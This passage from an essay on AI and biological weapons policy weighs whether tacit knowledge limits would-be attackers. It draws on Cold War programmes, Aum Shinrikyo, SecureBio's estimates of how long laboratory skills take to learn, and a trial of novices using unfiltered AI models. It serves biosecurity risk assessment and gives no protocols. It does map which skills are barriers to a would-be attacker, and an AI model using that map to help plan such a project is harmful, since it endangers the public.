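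The three years after the designers arrived are more revealing than the two before, because the designers could presumably have passed on any tips missing from the documents within weeks. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* attributes the extra time to adaptation. Every protocol reflects the equipment, supplies, staff and surroundings of the place where its authors worked, and people elsewhere have to rework it to suit their own conditions. But it is hard to say how much of the five years was due to adaptation, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes shortages, political meddling and rivalries in the Soviet system, which would have slowed any factory.

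Excellent scientists had to learn a great deal too. When the Soviet Union set up a new virus institute in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists, and experienced weapons scientists trained them. The recruits still took about five years to acquire the special expertise. The Americans started with no such teachers, and some told her they took about two decades to feel they knew enough. She adds that experience with one agent is little help with another, so a group that switches agents may have to start again.

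Harry Collins has also written about a harmless example of the same thing, from laser physics. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire quality so good that Western physicists suspected them of making the numbers up. The measurement involves hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Russian physicist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts that he greased the thread with oil from his own skin. His hosts then practised for about a year before they matched his results.

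The sapphire story supports her claim that knowing a trick is different from being able to do it. It also supports her claim that seeing somebody succeed matters, because the British would hardly have spent a year on a result they thought was fake. But the trick can be described in one sentence, which nobody had passed on. An AI system that had come across that sentence could have saved the British years of disbelief, though perhaps not the year of practice.

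### Know-how that dies out

Skills are lost with the people who have them unless those people teach someone else. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would have uninvented nuclear weapons in an "important (though qualified) sense", contrary to the common claim that this is impossible. The physics would still be in the textbooks, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention, because copying would no longer be enough.

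The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence from interviews with weapons designers and from the history of the bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

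This is good evidence that building a weapon takes much more than a description of one. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge in particular, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge took a massive effort. Both countries eventually got the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi also say that nothing they found rules out people building a crude device fairly quickly if they are willing to take short cuts, so their argument applies best to sophisticated weapons.

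A more recent case suggests that know-how can fade even without disarmament. In the early 2000s the American government wanted to make more of a foam material for its Trident missile warheads, but many of the specialists had retired, and the work ran into technical problems and rising costs. The example comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014). A reviewer retells it in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), in which several scholars debate the book with its author.

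After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research where they were, so that they would not move to countries such as Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this sensible at first, but the fragility of communal knowledge changed her mind. She concluded that in institutes where the important knowledge belonged to teams, the payments had preserved the expertise that caused concern. Nobody has a good way to measure this, however. *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), which deals with the scientists of a former weapons facility in Kazakhstan, calls for new ways to track how such knowledge erodes.

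### Why a biological agent is not yet a weapon

Many warnings about AI concern its help in designing or obtaining a dangerous organism. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this is only the beginning of a weapons programme. Several stages follow, each needing different specialists. The agent is alive throughout, so it can change, and it reacts badly to rough handling and new surroundings. Success at one stage can therefore be lost at the next. Both the American and the Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination they could not overcome, and both had agents that failed partway through.

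A chain of probabilities captures some of this, but it leaves out the work of fitting the stages together. People at one stage need to know what people at the next can use, and a late failure may be caused by a group that finished its part months earlier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that information and expertise therefore don't guarantee success, which also depends on how a programme organises and manages its people.

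The American programme shows how much this can matter. Over almost three decades it built up everything it needed for research, production and testing, and it could draw on scientists from the best universities. But it was repeatedly reorganised, had no unified management, and was a low priority for the government. It never produced a weapon that suited the armed forces. Her chapter on it is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure". The armed forces may not have wanted such weapons very much, which would explain some of the neglect.

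### Secrecy, and the failure of Aum Shinrikyo

Secrecy makes all of this harder. Secret programmes usually divide the work so that nobody knows more than necessary. But then a scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague has already solved the problem, or that the colleague exists. If a project's ten specialist groups can all talk to each other, there are 45 pairs that might exchange something useful. If each group can talk only to headquarters, there are ten channels, and every question has to go through managers who may not understand it.

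Secrecy also affects hiring. Leaders of a hidden programme need people who won't betray it, and the most loyal candidate is often not the most competent. Iraq began with some capable scientists but replaced them with supporters of the regime. In South Africa, a dentist ran one of the facilities. Frightened or unqualified staff have good reason to hide their failures, which makes it hard for the programme to learn from them. In the Soviet programme, some people faked results.

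Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, tried to make biological weapons in the years before 1995. It had more money and a more stable base than most terrorist groups, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says it operated more like a state. Yet almost nobody on the project knew much biology, and its head had no experience with the agents the group had chosen. When Aum moved its work from Tokyo to the area around Mount Fuji for security, it lost some of the know-how it had built up. It never produced a working biological weapon. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wondered whether American claims that such weapons were easy to make were a trick to waste terrorists' time.

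However, Aum did carry out a chemical attack in 1995, when its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The same leaders ran both the chemical and biological efforts under the same need for secrecy, so secrecy and poor management can't fully explain why the biological one failed. Either the group had better chemists than biologists, or living things are harder to work with, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says, and probably both are true.

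### Advice that the user cannot check

She therefore objects that untrained users cannot judge AI advice. She cites experiments in which AI-written laboratory instructions contained serious errors that a non-expert would have missed. An expert might notice the errors but would still have to test the advice in the laboratory. New equipment has always posed a similar problem, because when an experiment fails, the user needs enough experience to tell whether they or the machine caused the failure.

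In the interview she illustrates this with a nuclear weapons expert who asked an early version of ChatGPT about his own career. The answer was fluent and plausible, with quotations and footnotes, but parts of it were invented, including testimony to Congress that he had never given. He could spot the errors because the answer was about him. Models have improved a lot since then, so the story isn't a fair guide to how often current ones make things up. Users who don't know a subject still have trouble spotting errors, but how much that matters depends on how often the advice is wrong.

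As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a project depends on 50 pieces of advice, and a single uncorrected error ruins it. A beginner catches none of the errors, and an expert catches nine out of ten.

| Share of advice that is right | Beginner's chance of no uncorrected error | Expert's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 99% | 61% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99.5% |

The expertise to check advice makes an enormous difference when one piece of advice in ten is wrong, but it hardly matters when one in a thousand is. Real projects are more forgiving than this, because people can notice that something has failed and try again, but expertise still matters less as errors become rarer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about checking was therefore much stronger when chatbots were unreliable, and it gets weaker as they become more accurate.

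Her other argument, that even perfect instructions are still only explicit knowledge, does not depend on accuracy. Vogel makes a related point in *AI and bio threat assessments* about using AI to look for secret weapons programmes. She writes that AI systems work with data that people can quantify or codify, so they are no use for judging the tacit side of weapons work. She accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development, but thinks the possibility "remains distant".

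This seems right about advice in words, but less convincing about what machines can learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's example of tacit knowledge is the biologist who can see that cells look "happy" without being able to explain how. When her interviewer asked about a machine that could do this, she doubted it was possible and said a human would always have to be involved somewhere. But the melon program learned this kind of skill, judging by appearance, from examples, and biologists already use software that grades pictures of cells. Her doubt is more convincing for manual skills, or for skills that nobody has recorded examples of.

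### How much the record can prove

The history is a limited guide to the future because there are very few cases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares five programmes (the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes), and by her standard the last three failed. Even if each of those three had had a 50% chance of success, all of them would have failed one time in eight, so the count alone proves little. Her account of why each programme failed is better evidence, because it identifies causes that would also affect other groups.

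The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* argues from the historical record that if bioweapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have got satisfactory results. This assumes that many have tried, but few groups are known to have made a serious attempt, and most terrorists may prefer guns and explosives, which they know will work. The low number of successes could mean that bioweapons are hard to develop, that hardly anyone wants to develop them, or both.

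The argument also depends on what counts as success. The political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that the book never says clearly when a programme has succeeded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she defines a working weapon in a footnote as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and "not simply highly localized contamination". This definition excludes the 1984 attack in Oregon, in which members of a religious commune poisoned salad bars with salmonella and made about 750 people ill. Hymans also disputes the book's verdict on South Africa, whose programme did supply the assassination weapons it mainly existed to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is about mass killing, and a group with smaller aims may need much less skill and organisation.

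Hymans's most worrying example is a 1979 accident in which anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. He says it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet by her account, the Soviet Union had not yet finished developing its anthrax weapon. She replies that an accident is not a weapon. That is a reasonable answer about whether an army had something it could use, but the harm to people downwind would be the same. Hymans infers that mass killing may be easier than making a weapon that an army would accept, since an army needs predictable effects and has to protect its own troops. Still, the leak came from a large, experienced state facility, so it is not evidence that amateurs could do the same.

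Another difficulty is that the Soviet programme was badly run. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist in the debate, wondered how it ever produced anything useful, and said its trouble with genetic engineering was therefore a poor test of what the technology could do. A well-run programme with the same tools might have done better. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that some directors and politicians worked around the system, but their successes did not spread to the other institutes.

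Hymans suggested that Soviet scientists did better than Iraqi ones because they could hide from their political masters in a huge, fragmented programme. She rejected this, partly because South African scientists had almost complete freedom and still fell short. In her view, success depends on the interaction of many factors inside and outside a programme. This is realistic, but it makes her theory difficult to test, because some combination of factors can explain almost any result. Montgomery had hoped for a table comparing all five programmes on every factor; she liked the idea but said it might oversimplify.

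She does not claim that the barriers make biological weapons impossible. Montgomery asked whether it might be better to let hostile groups waste their efforts on weapons that would not work. She strongly disagreed, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union had both produced biological weapons and that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

### Forty years of warnings about new tools

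All five programmes began before 2000, and none had modern biotechnology or AI. In her introduction to the debate, the sociologist Lynn Eden asked whether the argument would still hold with CRISPR, a gene-editing method from 2012 that is much faster and more precise than earlier ones. People now ask the same question about AI.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that American intelligence officials were already saying in the mid-1980s that biological weapons were easy to make. Since then, people have expected DNA synthesis, synthetic biology, CRISPR and now AI to remove the need for skill. In her view, each tool made some tasks easier but created new problems that took skilled people to solve. Ten years after CRISPR appeared, she says, researchers were still learning how it behaved.

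Good evidence for this view comes from people who were trying to do something harmless. Jefferson and colleagues describe a student competition in which teams engineer living cells from standard biological parts. One student planned to do both computer modelling and laboratory work, but dropped the latter after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics. Parts that worked in one laboratory often failed in another. The more experienced members of an amateur group in Manchester said it had taken them weeks to learn to measure small amounts of liquid properly, though critics of this view would say that weeks are not long. Scientists at a workshop held by Jefferson and colleagues compared the field to aircraft manufacture, where standard parts have made planes more reliable but a member of the public still can't build and fly one.

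Past false alarms are a good reason to be sceptical of the next one, but a weaker reason to think that skill will remain as large a barrier. Most of the warnings said that skill would matter less over time, and to some extent it does, as Revill and Jefferson accept. CRISPR made trained geneticists much more productive, though it did not turn amateurs into geneticists, and in 2023 regulators approved the first treatment based on it. Her interviewer also mentioned a case where the sceptics were repeatedly wrong. The International Energy Agency predicted year after year that the price of solar panels would stop falling, but it kept falling.

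AI may differ from the earlier tools in a way that matters for her argument. A gene-editing kit helps with one task, whereas people can ask an AI system about problems at any stage, including those that the other tools create. If AI did enough of the work, a group would also need fewer members, and secrecy harms a small team less than a large one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would want to see this happen in real laboratories before believing it. She asks analysts to always specify who the user is, because a complete beginner, a working biologist and a former weapons scientist have very different skills and experience.

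Some readers accept her history but do not share her confidence about the future. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an online review of her book, calls it a valuable corrective to the belief that such weapons are trivially easy to make "given current technology". The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI may not transform the risk but could weaken the tacit knowledge barrier, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. Others think this has already happened. 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews about global risks, titled one passage "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier".

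## The view that the skill barrier is weaker than it looks

Some researchers think the tacit knowledge barrier was overrated even before chatbots existed. In the RAND paper *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI safety assessments underestimate the danger for two reasons. Assessors assume that nobody can develop a biological weapon without know-how that is hard to put into words. They also rely on benchmarks that overlook how much AI can help both novices and skilled people.

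The objection that risk assessments overlook skilled people holds regardless of who is right about tacit knowledge. Someone who has worked in a laboratory for years already has manual skill and a trained eye. For a new project, that person may mainly need explicit knowledge, which chatbots are best at supplying. An assessor who concludes that the risk is low because AI can't teach manual skill has therefore not accounted for trained people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that experience with one agent helps little with another, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

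Stephen Turner's commentary *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that Brent and McKelvey divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether an AI model could put guidance about each one into words. They define tacit knowledge as what people can't easily articulate, so knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words.

On that definition, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would agree that chatbots can't supply tacit knowledge. The remaining disagreement is whether the knowledge that people can put into words is enough to succeed.

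To support the claim that the skill barrier is weaker than it looks, Brent and McKelvey questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged their guidance accurate. But they assessed only the written guidance, not whether someone could carry it out. Brent is also a molecular biologist, so he knows what to ask and can recognise a good answer, and a beginner has neither advantage. Current models can presumably explain more than those three could, but a better explanation still wouldn't show that a beginner could act on it.

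In June 2025 Brent and McKelvey called for better benchmarks but warned that it might already be too late for them to make a difference. They published the final version of their paper that December. According to RAND's summary of it, better benchmarks might reduce the risk, but broader measures may still be needed.

### What one self-taught attacker shows

Their main historical case is the Norwegian far-right extremist who killed 77 people in July 2011. He had no formal scientific training, but working alone from what he found on the internet, he completed difficult chemical work and built a bomb. According to Turner's summary, written instructions weren't enough, and he had to choose between alternatives, work around practical constraints and repeatedly solve unexpected problems.

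That sounds like someone acquiring tacit knowledge by trial and error, so the case is better evidence that a person can acquire enough of it without a teacher than that difficult work doesn't require any. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that people have to work side by side for a long time to pass on personal know-how, although she allows that a group can build up its own over time. The Norwegian case suggests that one person sometimes can too.

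This case doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Most people who try something like this and give up leave no trace, so the record would look much the same whether one in ten succeeded or one in a thousand. The bomb also caused only eight of the deaths. The other 69 people died in a mass shooting, which required no chemistry.

The case also makes AI look less important in one respect. If a determined novice could do this with the internet of 2011, the skill barrier was lower than many people thought, so AI had less of it left to remove. Someone who argues both that the barrier was always weak and that AI changes everything needs to explain what AI adds. Most plausibly, it saves time and frustration, so that people with much less patience than the Norwegian could get as far as he did.

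### Whether success in chemistry carries over to biology

Brent and McKelvey think it does. According to Turner, they say the operations the attacker described are easily more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses. But complexity may be the wrong thing to compare, because a task with few steps can still be hard if a small mistake grows and the beginner can't see it.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, drew the opposite lesson from Aum Shinrikyo, which succeeded with chemical weapons and failed with biological ones. He and his colleagues interviewed former members of the group for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while in chemistry, "if you're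 appropriately trained, you follow the recipe".

Abi Olvera, a writer at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, suggests a reason in *Tacit Knowledge*. A trace of contamination usually doesn't matter in chemistry, she explains, but in biology a stray microbe multiplies and can take over. She thinks a person in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to understand why the work kept failing, or might never understand.

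Danzig's contrast is also an imperfect test. He was talking about chemists with suitable training, which the Norwegian lacked, so the Norwegian did better than the contrast would predict. Aum's head biologist was a virologist working on bacteria, and the group might have done better with someone who knew bacteria. A reader of Olvera's essay, who says they have worked with DNA, calls her account a slight exaggeration and attributes Aum's record to "freakish incompetence". This is only one anonymous comment, but it's a fair reason not to treat Aum as typical.

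The Norwegian case should probably raise our estimate of what a lone person could do in biology, but only somewhat. His persistence is the part that best applies to biology, and Aum was also very persistent. Danzig found it striking that the group kept returning to biological weapons after so many failures.

### Days for some skills, years for others

SecureBio is a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and tests AI models. In its paper *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience and sort skills by how long a person takes to learn them. They accept Collins's types of tacit knowledge but think they are the wrong way to sort skills when assessing risk, because some bodily skills come quickly with practice, and some expert judgement is very hard to acquire but unnecessary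 for doing harm.

| Skill | Time to learn, as Jia and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small amounts of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures, for which written remedies exist | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or local conditions | Months to years |
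| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues object that critics treat all of this as one barrier. They argue that calling both measuring liquids and diagnosing a mysterious failure "tacit knowledge" makes measuring liquids look harder than it is. They concede that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, because it often takes years of practice and access to mentors. But they say basic laboratory work is not, because training materials are easy to find, beginners can become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

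The critics' examples fit these estimates well. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can use a pipette, the standard tool for measuring small amounts of liquid, but a student could make 50 attempts in a day or two. The amateurs in Manchester whom Jefferson and colleagues described needed weeks to learn this, as the table predicts for people without supervision. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether weeks is a long time to spend learning the simplest skills.

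### Many people with basic skills, very few attacks

Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn these skills, citing an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year also take part in iGEM, an engineering biology competition, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

Yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in these sciences every year, while the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use such a weapon. Something other than a lack of basic skills must be holding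 back the people who already have them. They might not want to attack anyone, or harder obstacles might stop the few who do.

A lack of basic skills could still be holding back many other people. At 131,500 biology degrees a year over a 40-year career, about five million Americans would have one, or roughly 2% of adults. This estimate is too high, because universities awarded fewer biology degrees in the past. Suppose that one adult in a million wants to carry out a biological attack, which is an invented figure, and that biologists are as likely to want this as anyone else. About 265 people would then want to, and about five of them would have a biology degree. If everyone acquired basic laboratory skills, the number with both the desire and the skills would rise about fiftyfold, though this doesn't tell us how many could get any further.

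If SecureBio is right, the other 260 are only weeks or months of practice away from joining the five. Most violent people probably wouldn't put in that time, but the Norwegian attacker did, and AI might shorten the practice or make it less discouraging.

### From a teaching laboratory to a project alone

Students learn with support that a lone attacker would not have. Teachers choose experiments they know will work, someone else maintains the equipment, and students can always ask for help. The iGEM students also work in teams, and the 7,500 figure is the number who take part, regardless of how much they learn.

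The table partly allows for this by giving a longer time for manual techniques without supervision, but it gives no such figure for the other skills and no estimate for combining them. Someone who can perform each technique in a procedure may still lose track of a project that takes months and goes wrong in several places at once.

Working alone also has some advantages. Secrecy damaged the state programmes largely because it kept colleagues from talking to each other, and a lone person has no colleagues. Only part of such a project would need to be secret, because basic laboratory skills have innocent uses and many people learn them openly. A chatbot can also do some of a supervisor's work, such as answering questions at any hour, but it can't demonstrate a technique by hand or notice a mistake that the beginner hasn't thought to mention.

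Degrees and competitions are good evidence that people can learn basic skills, but weak evidence that a lone person could complete a long covert project, because almost nobody in those settings has tried anything like it.

### Which skills a harmful project needs

SecureBio's case depends on the claim that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic skills. If so, an attacker would not need the years of training it takes to become an expert. The claim is hard to debate in public because the best evidence for it would be a description of the path, which nobody should publish.

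People can still disagree about how often a project that looks routine on paper will turn out to need an expert. In a hypothetical project of 20 steps, a beginner can do every step unless something goes wrong that no document covers. If the chance of this is 1% at each step, and the steps are independent, the beginner has an 82% chance of never needing an expert. That falls to 36% if the chance per step is 5%, and to 12% if it is 10%. SecureBio and its critics could therefore agree on how long every skill takes to learn and still reach opposite conclusions, because they expect different numbers of undocumented problems.

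Trying again helps when a failure was bad luck, but it helps less when the same problem recurs because conditions differ from those the instructions assume. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the Soviet anthrax delay to adapting procedures to new conditions, and SecureBio's table also gives months to years for such adaptation. A person with improvised equipment would probably have more adapting to do than a student in a university laboratory. SecureBio would have to argue that the simplest path needs little adaptation, or that many procedures work even when conditions differ.

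AI could also change which skills are scarce. The table shows how long people take to learn, but a machine may learn the same skills faster. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks how to solve practical laboratory problems, using questions whose answers are meant not to be online. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of the experts.

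Jasper Götting, who works on the test at SecureBio, suggested to Transformer that people may call this knowledge tacit because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a language model can. If he is right, much of what experts call intuition is memory of many earlier cases. AI might then supply part of the judgement that takes people years to develop, leaving beginners to learn the manual techniques, which take only weeks.

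This is the most worrying possibility for anyone who relies on the skill barrier, but the test doesn't establish it. An expert wrote each question and chose the details that mattered. A beginner would have to notice that something looks wrong and describe it well enough for the AI to help, which may be much of the skill. Ho and Berg remain sceptical that question-and-answer tests show whether an AI would help real people. But they think sceptics overstate the importance of bodily skill at least somewhat, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above the other obstacles.

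### How much of the chain the argument covers

The evidence about biology concerns mainly the early part of a weapons project. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues dealt with recovering a virus, and Jia and colleagues say that their article is about laboratory procedures for producing pathogens. For Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, most of a weapons programme comes after that point. The Norwegian case runs from the first idea to the attack, but it involved chemistry. Brent and McKelvey therefore have to assume that the later stages of a biological project resemble those of the chemical one.

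Basic skills might be enough for someone with aims as modest as those of the salad-bar poisoners in Oregon. But people worry about AI and biology mostly because of attacks that could kill very large numbers of people, and an argument that basic skills are enough for some kinds of harm doesn't show that they are enough for such attacks.

### What teams know

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts get around the skill barrier by defining it narrowly. She says they treat tacit knowledge as a set of laboratory tips that somebody could write down, and leave out communal knowledge and the essential things people do in an experiment without being aware of them. She argues that because no individual can have all of this knowledge, replicating past work becomes very difficult or impossible when any part of it is missing.

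Jia and colleagues mention communal knowledge but say it can, in principle, still consist of unwritten tips and bodily skill. This conflicts with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that a team's knowledge exceeds the sum of what its members know. For example, excellent cooks who had never worked together would serve a bad dinner on their first night because they wouldn't have learned each other's timing.

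However, some communal knowledge is needed only because several people share the work, so a project small enough for one person could do without it, just as someone cooking alone has no timing to coordinate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim is about replicating or adapting *past* work, and most of the work she studied came from large state programmes. Reproducing what hundreds of specialists made probably requires knowing what they knew as a group, but we can't infer from this whether every route to harm needs that many specialists, or more than one.

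If the FBI was right, the anthrax letters suggest that one person can carry out some deadly biological attacks without a team. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, had sent the letters by himself, though he died before any trial. But Ivins had worked on anthrax for decades in a government laboratory, surrounded by colleagues, so his case shows what one expert can do and is weak evidence about what beginners can do.

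Machines may eventually let people use a team's knowledge without joining the team. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments, and says such laboratories can reduce the tacit knowledge users need. But AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. People also built and configured the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. A user with bad intentions would still depend on the expertise of the people who run the laboratory, and they might notice what the user was doing.

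### How far a beginner should get

SecureBio and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley make different predictions about a beginner who has accurate advice, an equipped laboratory and several months, but no human teacher. Both expect the beginner to learn the manual techniques. Both should also expect trouble with failures that no document covers, although Götting's explanation implies that a good enough AI could help there too. They disagree about whether the beginner could run a long procedure, recover from ordinary mistakes and make the instructions work in an unfamiliar place.

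A success rate alone can't show how strong the skill barrier is, because a beginner can fail through poor technique or through bad advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found that most beginners mastered one routine skill in eight weeks but few finished the main sequence of tasks, with or without AI. This result is weaker support for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley than it appears, because the AI models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, after going through the transcripts with a colleague.

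The two views differ most over what should happen as the advice improves. On SecureBio's view, beginners with more accurate models and more time should finish long procedures much more often, since they can learn most of what they need in weeks or months. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view implies that they should get through the routine parts but stall when results in their own laboratory stop matching the text, and that a better chatbot should get them only a little further.

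## Does AI advice help beginners succeed in the laboratory?

OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts on SecureBio's virology test in early 2025, a striking result then but an ordinary one by the end of the year. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), every leading model the institute tested could beat PhD-level experts at written troubleshooting, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. AI companies had been using tests like these to help rule out serious risk, which worked only while the models scored below experts. But as a researcher on the largest trial so far explains in an essay for the evaluation group METR (2026), the scores didn't show whether a beginner could use a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

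In 2024, RAND had small teams plan hypothetical biological attacks with or without a chatbot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports no significant difference between the two groups' plans. OpenAI ran a similar planning test of GPT-4, also in 2024, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students, and the small gains could have been due to chance.

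### 153 beginners, eight weeks

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the developers' misuse filters, so blocked answers were less likely to hide how much the models could help.

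Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five standard laboratory tasks. They had to measure small volumes accurately, keep cells alive and growing, join pieces of DNA, carry out a production step with a harmless product, and measure how much of a substance a sample contained. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which together stand in for work that worries biosecurity specialists.

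Staff told participants what to produce but almost nothing about how. They chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

Two common problems with such trials occurred on a small scale. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. New models, including GPT-5 in August, also came out during the trial, and the AI group got access to them.

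The set-up was easier than a real project because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to hide their work, and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder because they could not ask anyone for help or study between sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

### What the beginners managed

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The rates for single tasks come from a summary of the trial, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

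| Task | Internet plus AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Production step | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring a substance in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The most surprising result in the table is that more than half of the people with neither a teacher nor a chatbot learned to grow cells within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer, and they say the result challenges the assumption that people need a mentor for this. Keeping cells healthy takes sterile technique and an eye for how they look, the kind of skill Ben Ouagrham-Gormley illustrates with a biologist who can see that cells look "happy". The result fits SecureBio's claim that beginners can pick up many physical skills in weeks.

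Growing cells was also the task where AI seemed to help most. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. In that group 69% of people succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, just over the usual 5% cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and the probability fell below the cut-off. But the researchers compared the groups on several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one result would fall below the cut-off by chance. The benefit for growing cells is probably real, but the study needs to be repeated.

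### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the comparison between 5.2% and 6.6% depends on a few people. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of finishing by three-quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high.

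Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, with so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a doubling.

Luck in the random assignment may have mattered more than the totals suggest. Anyone attempting the production step had already learned to grow cells, so to finish the sequence they only had to succeed at that step and the DNA task. If success at the two were independent, multiplying the rates in the table would predict about two finishers in each group, but there were four in one and five in the other. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, though a few capable people seem to have done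 well at everything, like the skilled groups in the earlier invented example. If most completions come from such people, the trial's result depends heavily on how many of them are assigned to each group.

Because participants completed so few tasks, the researchers added an analysis after the trial. They fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. A tripling of success at a typical task is therefore unlikely, but AI could have no effect, hinder beginners slightly, or double their success. This analysis deserves a little less trust than one the researchers had committed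 to in advance.

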